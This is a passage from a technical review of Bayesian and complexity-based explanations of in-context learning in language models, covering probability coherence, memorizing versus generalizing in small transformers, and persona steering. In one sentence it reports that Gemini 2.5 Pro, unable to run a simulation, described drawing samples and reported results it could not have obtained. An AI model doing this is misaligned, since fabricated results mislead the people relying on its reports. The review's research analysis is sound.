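
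Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 60% heads, and the model forecasts 50% when the evidence comes in one order and 70% when it comes in another. The average of its forecasts is right, so all of its excess log loss comes from the effect of order. That excess is about 0.03 bits per flip, compared with the 0.97 bits of log loss that even a perfect forecaster would have on this coin.

After 256 observations of coin-like data, Qwen2.5 7B had a prediction loss 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's, and the 14B version's was 0.011 bits higher. These figures include a small adjustment that keeps every forecast probability above zero. Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a simple rule that forecasts the frequency observed so far. The models were closer to the Bayesian predictor than to this rule, especially after few observations, when the rule assigns zero probability to any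 outcome that hasn't yet occurred.

This is good evidence that the models predict well, but weaker evidence that they reason as a Bayesian would. In the example, a swing of 20 percentage points hardly affects the penalty, although it could change a medical decision. Averaging forecasts over orderings cannot increase the expected penalty for any predictor, Bayesian or not, so an improvement from averaging is little evidence of how the model works. A predictor that adds one head and one tail to its counts before calculating the frequency makes exactly the same forecasts as a Bayesian with a uniform prior, without representing any beliefs about the coin's bias.

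### Stated probabilities that do not add up

The coin studies mostly take a model's forecasts from its next-token probabilities. Researchers can also ask the model to state a probability as a number, which may differ from the token probabilities. They can test these stated probabilities by checking whether judgments about related events are consistent with each other, as coherent probabilities must be under any prior.

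Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, half of them about the weather and half about politics. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The sums were often not zero. Sums with as many positive as negative terms averaged near zero, but those with one extra positive term were too high, and those with two extra were too high by about twice as much. People make the same errors. The larger models were more coherent, but none was fully coherent.

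Zhu and Griffiths propose an explanation in which each judgment is itself a small Bayesian inference. The model draws N samples from a coherent underlying belief θ and combines them with a prior centered on 0.5, whose strength is β. The average judgment is then

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

which pulls every answer towards the middle. With ten samples and β = 1, underlying beliefs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 for the three terms above become judgments of 0.333, 0.25 and 0.5. The beliefs satisfy the equation exactly, but the judgments add up to 0.083. Like the sampling model of Vul and colleagues, this attributes irrational answers to a sensible procedure with few samples.

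Other explanations also fit this pattern. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would produce it, although the tested models' answers did vary. It would also appear if random noise distorted the samples, and Zhu and Griffiths say that their data do not distinguish this theory from their own. Their argument for the Bayesian version relies partly on exchangeability, which they admit may not strictly hold for the tokens of a prompt.

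Newer models still make some incoherent probability judgments. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, under which an event's probability must equal the average of its probabilities under each hypothesis, weighted by the probabilities of the hypotheses. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models. Persistent errors were specific to particular questions and unrelated to the length of the model's reasoning. If longer reasoning simply meant more samples, it should have made the judgments more coherent.

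Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested coherence with Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose probabilities break the rules of probability. Someone who gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative should be willing to pay 1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out 1, and so lose 0.10 either way. They used 30 scenarios based on forecasting questions to check whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 1, whether a less demanding event was rated at least as probable as a more demanding one, and whether rewording a question changed the answer.

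Asking the related questions in separate chats exposed a violation in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. When the questions came one after another in the same chat, the rate dropped to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The test counts any discrepancy, however small, and the models' answers were partly random, so the high rate across chats is weak evidence of how large the errors were.

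The improvement within a chat suggests that the models use their earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found a similar effect when they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two hospital workers was the doctor, given that one had performed surgery. Claude almost always put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at 0%, which by Bayes' rule makes the surgeon certain to be the doctor. When Claude gave that figure first, it put the chance that the surgeon was the doctor at 100% in all 210 trials. When the question about the doctor came first, its median answer was 95%.

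### What reasoning and code change

Filbry and colleagues then tested how models update over a series of observations, with and without written reasoning. In 20 Questions, the model asked yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. The number of possible animals has no fixed limit, so the researchers had no external posterior to compare with and tested whether the model's judgments were internally consistent. They asked the model how probable each answer would be for each animal, multiplied those probabilities, and compared the result with the model's overall judgment.

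In their second test, ProteinWorld, the correct answer does not depend on the model. The researchers invented protein types, gave each a set of hidden properties with known distributions, and described experiments that provide evidence about those properties. The prompt contained the prior and all the distributions, and the model had to report a posterior over eight proteins after each of up to six experiments. The posterior can be calculated with a formula in the simple version but requires simulation in the hard one.

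Without written reasoning, all five models tested on 20 Questions and simple ProteinWorld moved far from the Bayesian answer after a few observations. In the end, they gave the true animal or protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior on simple ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B identified the protein as successfully as the Bayesian agent. In 20 Questions, it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

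In a smaller example with four proteins, one measurement had a likelihood of about 0.354 under the first protein, 0.012 under another, and practically zero under the other two. With equal priors, the first protein's posterior is 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma gave that protein a probability of 0.643. With reasoning, it wrote out the likelihoods, multiplied them by the prior, rescaled the results and arrived at 0.967.

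Reasoning alone was not enough for the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that the problem needed simulation but had no way to run one. In one case it described drawing samples anyway and reported results it could not have obtained. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python, it wrote a working simulation. The table compares the answers from this simulation with a reference posterior that the researchers also computed by simulation.

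| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.266 |

The remaining differences are about as large as the randomness of two simulations would produce. Across all the hard problems, Gemini with code stayed close to the reference posterior and identified the protein as well as the Bayesian did.

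### Computing Bayes' rule in writing

These successes do not confirm the theory that earlier studies were testing, which is Xie and colleagues' claim that training on text makes a network's next-token probabilities behave like a posterior predictive. Gemma reached its answer by writing out the arithmetic. Its immediate answer of 0.643 is the better test of the claim, and it was far from correct.

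The written calculations fit a different explanation, which is that models learn to apply Bayes' rule in training. Textbooks and websites explain the rule many times, and rewards for correct answers teach a model to apply such rules carefully. This explanation predicts that a model could follow other rules just as well. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, using evidence from historical criminal trials. They prompted models to update by Bayes' rule or by one of several rules that describe human biases, such as moving only part of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior. Large models could approximately follow all of these rules. When they were given no rule, their beliefs correlated moderately with estimated Bayesian posteriors.

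So a model can apply Bayes' rule without having it built into the way it learns from a prompt. If the rule is built in, the model's forecasts should follow it wherever the prompt resembles the training text, even when the model answers immediately. If the model instead calculates the answer, it should succeed when it identifies a probability problem, has the likelihoods and has room to write out the steps, and its mistakes should look like failed calculations. In ProteinWorld, the reasoning models' mistakes on the simple version were mostly arithmetic slips or calculations that ran out of space. But the prompt supplied every likelihood, and people asking for advice on a medical symptom or a business plan rarely provide such numbers.

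Rational analysis can still describe the model, its written steps and its Python program as one system, since together they come close to the correct solution, which is still Bayes' rule. But the explanation now depends on rewards for correct answers and on how much the model can write, and no longer follows from next-token prediction alone. Researchers need probes and causal interventions to test separately whether the activations contain an accurate posterior before the model writes anything.

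### Bayesian under which assumptions?

Defenders of the Bayesian approach can correctly reply that no system is Bayesian in the abstract, and that researchers should ask under which assumptions a model's behavior is Bayesian. Ku and colleagues make a mild version of this reply in their case for imperfect Bayesian models. But unless the allowed assumptions are limited, calling a model Bayesian is an empty claim, because every language model qualifies. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and its forecast for the next token is already a conditional probability, equal to the probability of the text with that token added divided by the probability of the text without it. One can call each complete text a hypothesis, treat the model's probabilities as the prior, and describe every forecast as a perfect Bayesian update.

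The claim gains content only when the researcher restricts the hypotheses or the prior, and each relaxation gives some of that content up.

| Finding | Assumption that would accommodate it | Prediction given up |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts favor heads before any flips | The prior favors heads | A first forecast of 50% |
| Recent flips count for more | The coin may change | The same forecast for every order |
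| Judgments of related events don't add up | Each judgment uses few samples and a prior centered on 0.5 | Stated probabilities that obey the rules of probability |
| Forecasts depend on the order of examples | Only the average over orderings has to be Bayesian | What the model will say in any one conversation |

With a uniform prior and a coin whose bias doesn't change, the theory has no free parameters and predicts a forecast of 2/3 for heads on the next flip after seven heads in ten. But if the prior, the rate of forgetting and the order can all vary, almost any forecast is possible.

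Researchers can limit this freedom by requiring one set of assumptions to fit many results. Falck and colleagues considered whether an unusual prior could reconcile GPT-3.5's behavior with Bayes' rule. Explaining its overconfidence after a few coin flips would require a very strong prior close to the truth, but that prior would also make it confident after many flips, when it was actually too uncertain. Similarly, a rate of forgetting fitted to one sequence is easier to prove wrong if the same rate must also fit other coins and other orders of flips. For a stricter test, researchers can train a network on tasks from a known distribution, which lets them write down a memorizing predictor and a generalizing predictor before they look at the network's behavior.

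## Adding a cost for complexity to explain which strategies models learn

Networks trained on tasks from a known distribution often behave differently from the ideal predictor for those tasks. Two 2023 results showing this led to the clearest resource-rational model of a network so far.

### Networks that generalize, and networks that stop

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on linear regression (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*). Each task was a list of eight weights that the network was not shown. The prompt gave up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and a target equal to their weighted sum plus noise, and the network had to predict the next target. All the training prompts came from a fixed set of tasks, and the researchers varied the number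 of tasks in that set.

When the set of training tasks is fixed, the predictor with the lowest possible training loss infers which of those tasks produced the examples. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like this predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, the networks behaved more like ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the weights from the examples alone and so works on any task. The effect of more training data changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More data made networks below the threshold specialize further in their training tasks, but it brought those above it closer to ridge regression, even though specializing would have lowered their training loss.

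In-context learning can also disappear as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave networks eight labeled images of handwritten characters and asked for the label of a ninth. During training, each character always had the same label, so a network could either copy the label of a matching image in the prompt or recall it from its weights. To measure copying, they tested the networks on prompts with randomly assigned labels, where recall doesn't work. Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while the training loss kept improving. Earlier experiments with the same setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Using more characters slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

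These results are hard to explain together. It is unclear why a network would learn the general strategy at all if the specialized one gives a lower training loss, or why further training would remove the general strategy if something favors it.

### Two ideal predictors for balls and urns

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains both results with one model and tests it on regression, a classification task similar to Singh's, and a simpler task with balls and urns. Each urn contains balls of m types in fixed proportions. The researchers draw D urns at random, with every set of proportions equally likely, and train the network only on these. D is called the task diversity. Each training sequence consists of balls drawn with replacement from one of the urns, and the network predicts the type of the next ball.

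The memorizing predictor has a prior that covers only the D training urns. It works out how probable each urn is given the balls so far and averages their proportions:

P(next ball is type k) = Σ P(urn d | balls so far) × (share of type k in urn d)

The generalizing predictor has a prior that covers every possible urn. If n balls have come up so far and n_k of them were of type k, its forecast is

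P(next ball is type k) = (n_k + 1) / (n + m)

With two types of ball, this is the same rule as for a coin with a uniform prior.

Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 30%, and the rest are blue. After three red balls and one blue, the likelihoods are 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102 and 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.019, so the first urn has a posterior of 0.84. The memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.3, or about 0.72, while the generalizing predictor gives it 4/6, or about 0.67.

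The difference is much larger for an unfamiliar urn. If half the balls are red and 100 draws produce 50 of each color, the memorizing predictor favors the 30% urn by about 800,000 to 1 and forecasts red with a probability of 0.30. The generalizing predictor forecasts 51/102, or 0.50, the correct probability.

On the training urns, however, the memorizing predictor learns faster from the prompt. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate that it needs a number of balls proportional to log D to recognize an urn, after which its error shrinks exponentially. The generalizing predictor has to estimate all the proportions from scratch, and its excess loss shrinks only as (m − 1)/(2n). Cagnetta and Christensen object to the name "memorizing" because this predictor stores the urns, not the training sequences, so it can still predict new sequences from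 those urns.

The regression and classification tasks have similar pairs of predictors. In regression, the generalizing predictor is ridge regression, and the memorizing one averages over the training tasks. In classification, the generalizing predictor copies the label of a similar item in the prompt, and the memorizing one compares the item being classified with items from training.

### Deriving the odds between the two strategies

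Wurgaft and colleagues trained small networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks and compared their outputs with both predictors throughout training. After a short initial phase, the outputs were close to one predictor or the other, or to a blend of the two. They therefore model the network as a Bayesian that is uncertain which strategy is right:

forecast = P(M | training data) × M's forecast + P(G | training data) × G's forecast

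Here M is the memorizing predictor and G the generalizing one. The formula is a posterior predictive in which the hypotheses are whole strategies. What remains is to work out how the posterior changes during training. The log posterior odds of M over G are

η = ln [P(training data | M) / P(training data | G)] + ln [P(M) / P(G)]

and M's weight in the blend is 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

The evidence term comes from the loss, which is a negative log probability. A predictor with an average loss of L therefore gives N training samples a log likelihood of −N × L, so the evidence for M grows as N × ΔL, where ΔL is G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's. An ideal learner would need only this term to choose between M and G.

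Networks learn more slowly than that. In many experiments, a network's loss falls with the amount of training approximately as a power law,

L(N) ≈ L(∞) + A/N^α

where A and α are constants. Adding up A/n^α over the first N steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α). Wurgaft and colleagues use this total to estimate how many samples' worth of evidence the network has absorbed, which they write as γN^(1−α). If α is 0.5, four times as much training supplies only twice as much evidence.

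This step is looser than the rest of the derivation. The sum is of the excess loss the network still has at each step, not the loss it has eliminated. Strictly, γ should also differ between the two predictors, because the derivation divides by each predictor's own loss, but Wurgaft and colleagues treat it as a constant. They also fit α to the networks' forecasts instead of measuring it from loss curves. The power law motivates the exponent, but the exponent's value only describes how slowly these networks changed strategy.

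The prior term contains the cost of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it. A standard prior in the theory of induction gives each program a probability proportional to 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves it. Several earlier studies found that neural networks also favor simple solutions, but a network may not pay for complexity at the same rate as a computer program. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore use 2^(−K^β), with β as a free parameter. The full expression is

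η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − C, where C = ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

This has the same structure as the general resource-rational formula, with predictive accuracy as the benefit and complexity as the cost. The cost applies to what the network learns and does not depend on prompt length. The benefit grows with training while the cost stays fixed, so the best strategy can change during training.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the researchers estimate it by compression. For each predictor, they take the Python code that implements it, remove the comments, add any data it needs, and run four standard compression programs on the result. The smallest compressed size is their estimate. The memorizing predictor includes a table of all the training urns, so its size increases with D, while the generalizing predictor needs no table.

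The exponent β strongly affects the prior odds. Suppose M compresses to 20,000 bits and G to 4,000. With β = 1, the prior odds against M are 2 to the power of 16,000, which no realistic amount of training could overcome. With β = 0.5, the odds fall to 2 to the power of 78 (141 − 63). These odds are still enormous, but evidence from many thousands of training steps can outweigh them.

### When memorizing takes over

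The two strategies have equal weight when η = 0. Solving for N gives the crossover time:

N* = [C / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α = 0.5, γ = 1, the loss difference is 0.1 and the complexity term is 10, then N* = (10/0.1)² = 10,000 steps. The table shows how the blend changes before and after that point.

| Training steps | Evidence for M | Log posterior odds | Weight on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
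| 6,400 | 8 | −2 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 14,400 | 12 | 2 | 88% |
| 22,500 | 15 | 5 | 99.3% |

Doubling the complexity term to 20 quadruples N* to 40,000 steps. Adding more tasks usually also reduces the loss difference. A large collection of urns covers the possible proportions densely, so averaging over them gives nearly the same forecasts as the generalizing predictor. If the complexity term doubles and the loss difference halves to 0.05, N* rises to 160,000 steps.

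This accounts for both puzzles. With few tasks, the table of tasks is small and the loss difference is large, so the network memorizes almost immediately. With an intermediate number, the network generalizes at first because generalizing is simpler, then switches to memorizing once the evidence for it outweighs its added complexity, as in Singh's experiments. With many tasks, training ends before the switch, so the network appears to generalize permanently, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues.

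The formula also wrongly implies that an untrained network would generalize almost perfectly. To avoid this, Wurgaft and colleagues apply the model only once some blend of the two predictors matches the network reasonably well. They chose the cutoff by judgment and used a stricter one for regression. The model therefore explains which of two strategies a network uses once it can carry out both, but not how it learns them.

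### How well the model predicts

The researchers tested the model on 72 maps. Each map covered many checkpoints from each of 11 training runs, which used different numbers of tasks. The maps differed in task type, prompt length, number of dimensions and network width. For each map, the researchers fitted α, β and γ to the network's forecasts at 80% of the combinations of task diversity and training time, and held out the other 20% to test the model's predictions. An earlier method that also treated networks as blends fitted separate weights for every combination and would have required more than 900 parameters for many of these maps.

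Averaged across the maps, the model explained 97% of the variance in the networks' forecasts in regression, its agreement with the networks in classification was 0.92, and its rank correlation with them for the urns was 0.97. In all three tasks, the fitted weight on M also correlated at 0.98 or higher with a separate measure of whether the network's outputs were nearer to M or to G. These are very good fits for three parameters, although the free choices in the cost term and the cutoff affect how much they prove.

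Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the formula without parts of it. Without β, the penalty for complexity was far too harsh. Without α, the predicted switch to memorizing came much too quickly. Predicting when the networks switch therefore depends on how steeply the penalty rises with complexity and how slowly evidence accumulates, not only on a general preference for simplicity.

The researchers checked several of the formula's predictions. As predicted, the weight on M followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α), and behavior changed fastest near the crossover. The formula also predicts that the time to the crossover grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. To test this, they trained networks on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million, compared with 100,000 steps in the main experiments. The crossover time did grow more than proportionally,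 but with these two largest sets the networks switched later than the model predicted.

Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted β fell as width increased. This would make sense if larger networks can store a table of tasks more easily. But β is fitted separately for each width, so the model describes the effect of network size but doesn't predict it.

One prediction contradicts Raventós and colleagues, who concluded that above the threshold, additional training only makes a network generalize better. According to the formula, the network should keep moving towards memorizing as long as M has any advantage in loss. In regression with 256 or 512 tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues found that the networks moved closer to both predictors during training, but approached M faster. They call this a refutation of the earlier conclusion. The result shows that measuring only the distance from ridge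 regression can miss a drift towards memorizing, but these networks were still approaching ridge regression, as Raventós and colleagues had reported for theirs. The prediction that networks will eventually switch to memorizing at high diversity is an extrapolation. Raventós and colleagues extended the training of their smaller networks to 2 million steps and saw no sign of a switch above the threshold.

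### Late plateaus and a repaired cost

The clearest departures from the formula come late in training. The formula predicts that M's weight will eventually approach 100% as long as memorizing gives a lower loss. But in many networks trained at a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network's parameters, M's weight leveled off well below 100%.

The researchers suspected that large adjustments were preventing the networks from settling into the best solution. They tried annealing, or gradually reducing the learning rate, and some of the networks then followed the predicted course more closely. The idea comes from a classic result that a random search is more likely to find the best overall solution if its randomness is reduced slowly. But the effect was fragile. In one regression experiment, annealing worked when the learning rate rose over the first 500 steps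 of training and failed when it rose over the first 5,000. Longer training could also bring the plateau back.

The formula has no term for the learning rate, so it can't predict when annealing will help. This is a problem for an explanation that treats training as approximately optimal, because the learning rate, a routine technical setting, partly determines how close to optimal the network gets. As an odd practical consequence, the networks in these experiments that followed the Bayesian course more closely lost their ability to handle new tasks sooner.

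A different problem appeared in classification with 16 dimensions. The formula did not predict how readily the networks memorized small numbers of items, because the two predictors had similar losses and compressed code of about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of the generalizing predictor by five in these three conditions. The model then fit well, although it still gave memorizing too little weight for some small sets of items.

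The adjustment suggests that copying a label from the prompt is much harder for a transformer to learn than you would expect from its short Python program. The compression estimate also leaves out the software library that both programs call, so any operation the library provides adds little to the estimate. A better estimate would measure each strategy's complexity from the network itself.

### Two other routes to the tradeoff

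Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, use such a measure. They start from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many different parameter settings give the same behavior. For a Bayesian that has seen n samples, the theory gives the log odds of the memorizing solution over the generalizing one as approximately

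n × (difference in loss) − ln n × (difference in complexity)

The researchers measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which works like a count of the parameters a solution actually uses. They estimate it by making small random changes to a trained network's weights and recording how much the loss rises. If many such changes barely raise the loss, the solution counts as simple.

In regression experiments by Carroll and colleagues, networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then specialized in their training tasks. Networks trained on 362 or more stayed close to ridge regression. As the theory predicts, the estimated complexity of the memorizing networks increased with the number of tasks, and it overtook that of ridge regression at about the number where temporary generalization first appeared. But beyond 32 tasks it stopped rising, which the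 theory does not predict. The researchers suggest that these networks may not have fully learned the memorizing solution.

Both formulas predict a switch from the simple strategy to the accurate one, but they differ in how much added complexity delays it. With a loss difference of 0.01 and a complexity difference of 20, Carroll's formula puts the crossover at about 19,800 samples. Doubling the complexity difference moves it to about 42,600, slightly more than twice as many. In Wurgaft's formula with α = 0.5, doubling the complexity term makes the crossover four times as late. The version without α failed, which is some evidence that networks accumulate evidence more slowly than Carroll's formula implies. However, Carroll and colleagues apply their formula to ordinary training only qualitatively, because a network adjusting its weights step by step does not update on samples as a Bayesian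 would.

The local learning coefficient exists only for a trained network, so researchers cannot calculate it in advance for an ideal predictor, which Wurgaft and colleagues can do with compressed code. The coefficient is therefore less useful as a starting point for numerical predictions, although it better measures the complexity of the network itself.

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) derives a preference for simplicity from next-token prediction. Suppose someone has to send a sequence one item at a time, using as few bits as possible. Each item takes a number of bits equal to the negative logarithm (in base 2) of the probability forecast for it, so the total equals the next-token loss summed over the sequence. Take four heads in a row from an unknown coin. A forecaster with a uniform prior gives them probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5,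 for a total of 2.32 bits. If both sides already knew that the coin always lands heads, the flips would take no bits to send, so all 2.32 bits come from having to learn about the coin from its flips. Complicated patterns generally take more data to learn and so add more bits. Training a network to reduce this total over many tasks therefore favors one that finds simple patterns quickly.

To test this, Elmoznino and colleagues trained some networks to predict the next item and others to reproduce items already in the prompt, which rewards fitting the examples but not predicting new ones. The networks trained to predict the next item generalized better from short prompts, and the difference disappeared as the prompts got longer, as the theory predicts. Training on next-item prediction does not guarantee success, though. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, GPT-4 predicted the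 feedback worse than a baseline that only used how often each answer had appeared in the prompt.

Wurgaft and colleagues cite Elmoznino's argument as support for a tradeoff between loss and complexity, but that argument concerns the complexity of the pattern a network infers from one prompt, while Wurgaft's cost applies to the strategy the network stores in its weights for handling all prompts. A network could store a large table of urns and still infer a very simple pattern from each prompt, namely which urn the prompt came from. Elmoznino's argument therefore explains why in-context learners find simple patterns, but not why a network would delay building the table.

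The same coding method could still improve the estimate of the cost. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes how to encode training data in order, using a model trained on the earlier items to predict each later one. The total code length covers both the data and the final model, and one can estimate the length of the model alone from it. Because the method retrains the network as it goes, this estimate depends on the network's architecture and training method, unlike the size of a Python program.

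### Extensions and limits

In October 2026, Cagnetta and Christensen revisited the urn task and derived how much data each strategy requires, with no fitted parameters. Describing D urns takes D(m − 1) independent numbers. With N training sequences of T balls each, an ideal learner's excess loss over the memorizing predictor is about D(m − 1)/(2NT), so the learner must see many more balls than there are numbers to estimate before it comes close to that predictor. The generalizing rule takes about m² numbers regardless of the number of urns, so with enough urns it becomes learnable first. One-layer transformers closely matched both predictions.

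In this theory, the amount of data needed to memorize grows in direct proportion to the number of urns, while the training time in Wurgaft's experiments grows faster. The two results are compatible because Cagnetta and Christensen vary the size of a fixed training set and search for the best way to train on it, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues supply new sequences at every step and count the steps.

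A rough calculation shows that these quantities can differ greatly. With 256 urns and eight types of ball, there are 1,792 numbers to learn. Wurgaft's networks saw 64 sequences of 128 balls at each step, so 22 steps supplied about 100 balls for every number. Yet the researchers trained for 2 million steps to observe the switch. The networks had the evidence needed to describe the urns almost from the start, so slow training probably delayed memorizing. A complete resource-rational model would have to explain that slowness, which α and γ currently only describe.

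Wurgaft's model also allows only two strategies. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) compared networks to four ideal predictors on sequences in which each state depends on the one before it. The predictors either memorize or generalize, using the frequencies of either single states or neighboring pairs. Early in training, nearly all the networks generalized from single-state frequencies. Networks with few training sources then moved to memorizing, while those with more generalized from pairs, sometimes only temporarily. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that adding such strategies to their formula would be straightforward, but Gibson's study did not test the formula.

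Gibson and colleagues' work suggests an answer to a question that Carroll and colleagues left open, which is why networks trained on very many tasks never seem to stop generalizing. Gibson and colleagues found that the period of generalization lengthened rapidly as the number of sources approached a certain value. They hypothesize that above this value the network cannot store and retrieve the sources reliably, so it generalizes indefinitely. In resource-rational terms, memorizing is then no longer among the procedures the system can run. Wurgaft's formula has no such limit. Its penalty on memorizing grows with the number of tasks but never rules memorizing out, so the network must eventually memorize if doing so gives a lasting advantage in loss. Gibson and colleagues explain what happens inside the network during the earlier switch by competition between circuits, which is a separate kind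 of explanation.

Another limit is that Wurgaft and colleagues tested the blended forecasts only on sequences from the training tasks. The formula gives each strategy the same weight whatever the prompt contains, but an ideal Bayesian that saw 100 balls from an unfamiliar urn would treat them as evidence for the generalizing predictor and give that predictor more weight. These fits don't show whether the networks do the same.

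Predictions outside the training tasks are possible in a simpler case. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, drew new parameters for every training sequence, so there was no fixed set of tasks to memorize. In one experiment, each token stood for a pair of symbols that followed independent patterns. Feder and Urbanke then scrambled the token labels, so that the patterns were no longer independent, and calculated the excess loss of a Bayesian predictor that still assumed independence. For one type of source, the calculation gave 2.237 bits per token, and the transformer's measured value was 2.309. The calculation also correctly predicted that changing both patterns partway through a sequence would add about twice as much excess loss as changing one. These tests needed no fitted cost of complexity, but they also did not involve a choice between memorizing and generalizing.

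All of these experiments used small networks and artificial tasks. Applying Wurgaft's formula to a language model would require a list of the tasks in its training data, and Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or measure their diversity. Without that list, researchers cannot write down the memorizing predictor, calculate its advantage in loss or compress its table. Those who study large models must therefore choose their hypotheses another way and estimate the prior from the model's behavior.

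## Predicting how prompts and activation steering shift behavior

Even without a list of every task in a large model's training data, researchers can study one trait at a time. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) consider just two hypotheses about an assistant, that it has a given persona or that it does not. A persona here is a consistent pattern of answers, such as a narcissist might give. They predict how the balance between the two hypotheses shifts when someone adds examples to the prompt or steers the activations.

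### Examples as evidence, steering as a change of prior

In the main experiments, each prompt asked the model a series of yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement. All the questions except the last came with the answer that fit the persona. The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to the fitting answer on the last question. The fitting answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a general tendency to answer "yes" would not help.

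By Bayes' rule, the log posterior odds of the persona are its log prior odds plus the evidence from the examples. Every example favors the persona over the alternative, so the evidence should grow in proportion to N, the number of examples. In practice, each additional example has less effect, and Bigelow and colleagues write the evidence as γN^(1−α), the discounted form that Wurgaft and colleagues used for training data.

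To make a steering vector, the researchers average the model's activations over answers that fit the persona, do the same for answers that don't, and subtract. Their account of what this vector does depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each concept as a direction among its activations. If a simple probe can read the log odds of the persona from the position along that direction, then adding the vector with strength m raises the log odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. A shift that doesn't depend on the prompt works like a change in the prior. The whole model is

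log odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log prior odds without steering. The probability of a fitting answer is the sigmoid of the log odds, 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), which traces an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

One could also describe steering as a fixed piece of extra evidence, since Bayes' rule adds its effect on the log odds to that of the examples. Unlike extra examples, though, steering has the same effect however many examples the prompt already contains. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, adding four examples raises the log odds by 2 in an empty prompt and by only 0.32 in a prompt that already has 36, while steering that raises the log odds by 2 in the first prompt also does so in the second.

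### When behavior switches

The switch point, like the earlier crossover between generalizing and memorizing, is where the log odds equal zero:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the switch happens at 6² = 36 examples. Steering that contributes +2 lowers this number to 4² = 16, and steering that contributes −2 raises it to 8² = 64. The table gives the probability of an answer that fits the persona.

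| Examples in the prompt | Steering worth −2 | No steering | Steering worth +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Steering from −2 to +2 changes the probability by less than 2 percentage points with an empty prompt and by 76 points with a prompt of 36 examples. The same steering vector can therefore appear to have almost no effect in one test and a large effect in another, even though it shifts the log odds equally in both.

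### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B with five questionnaires, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They used 25 different numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, and drew 100 random sets of examples for each. Combining these with 29 steering strengths gave 725 average probabilities per questionnaire, and they fitted the four parameters a, b, γ and α to these averages. For the held-out predictions, they divided the steering strengths into ten groups of neighboring values and predicted the results for each group from the other nine.

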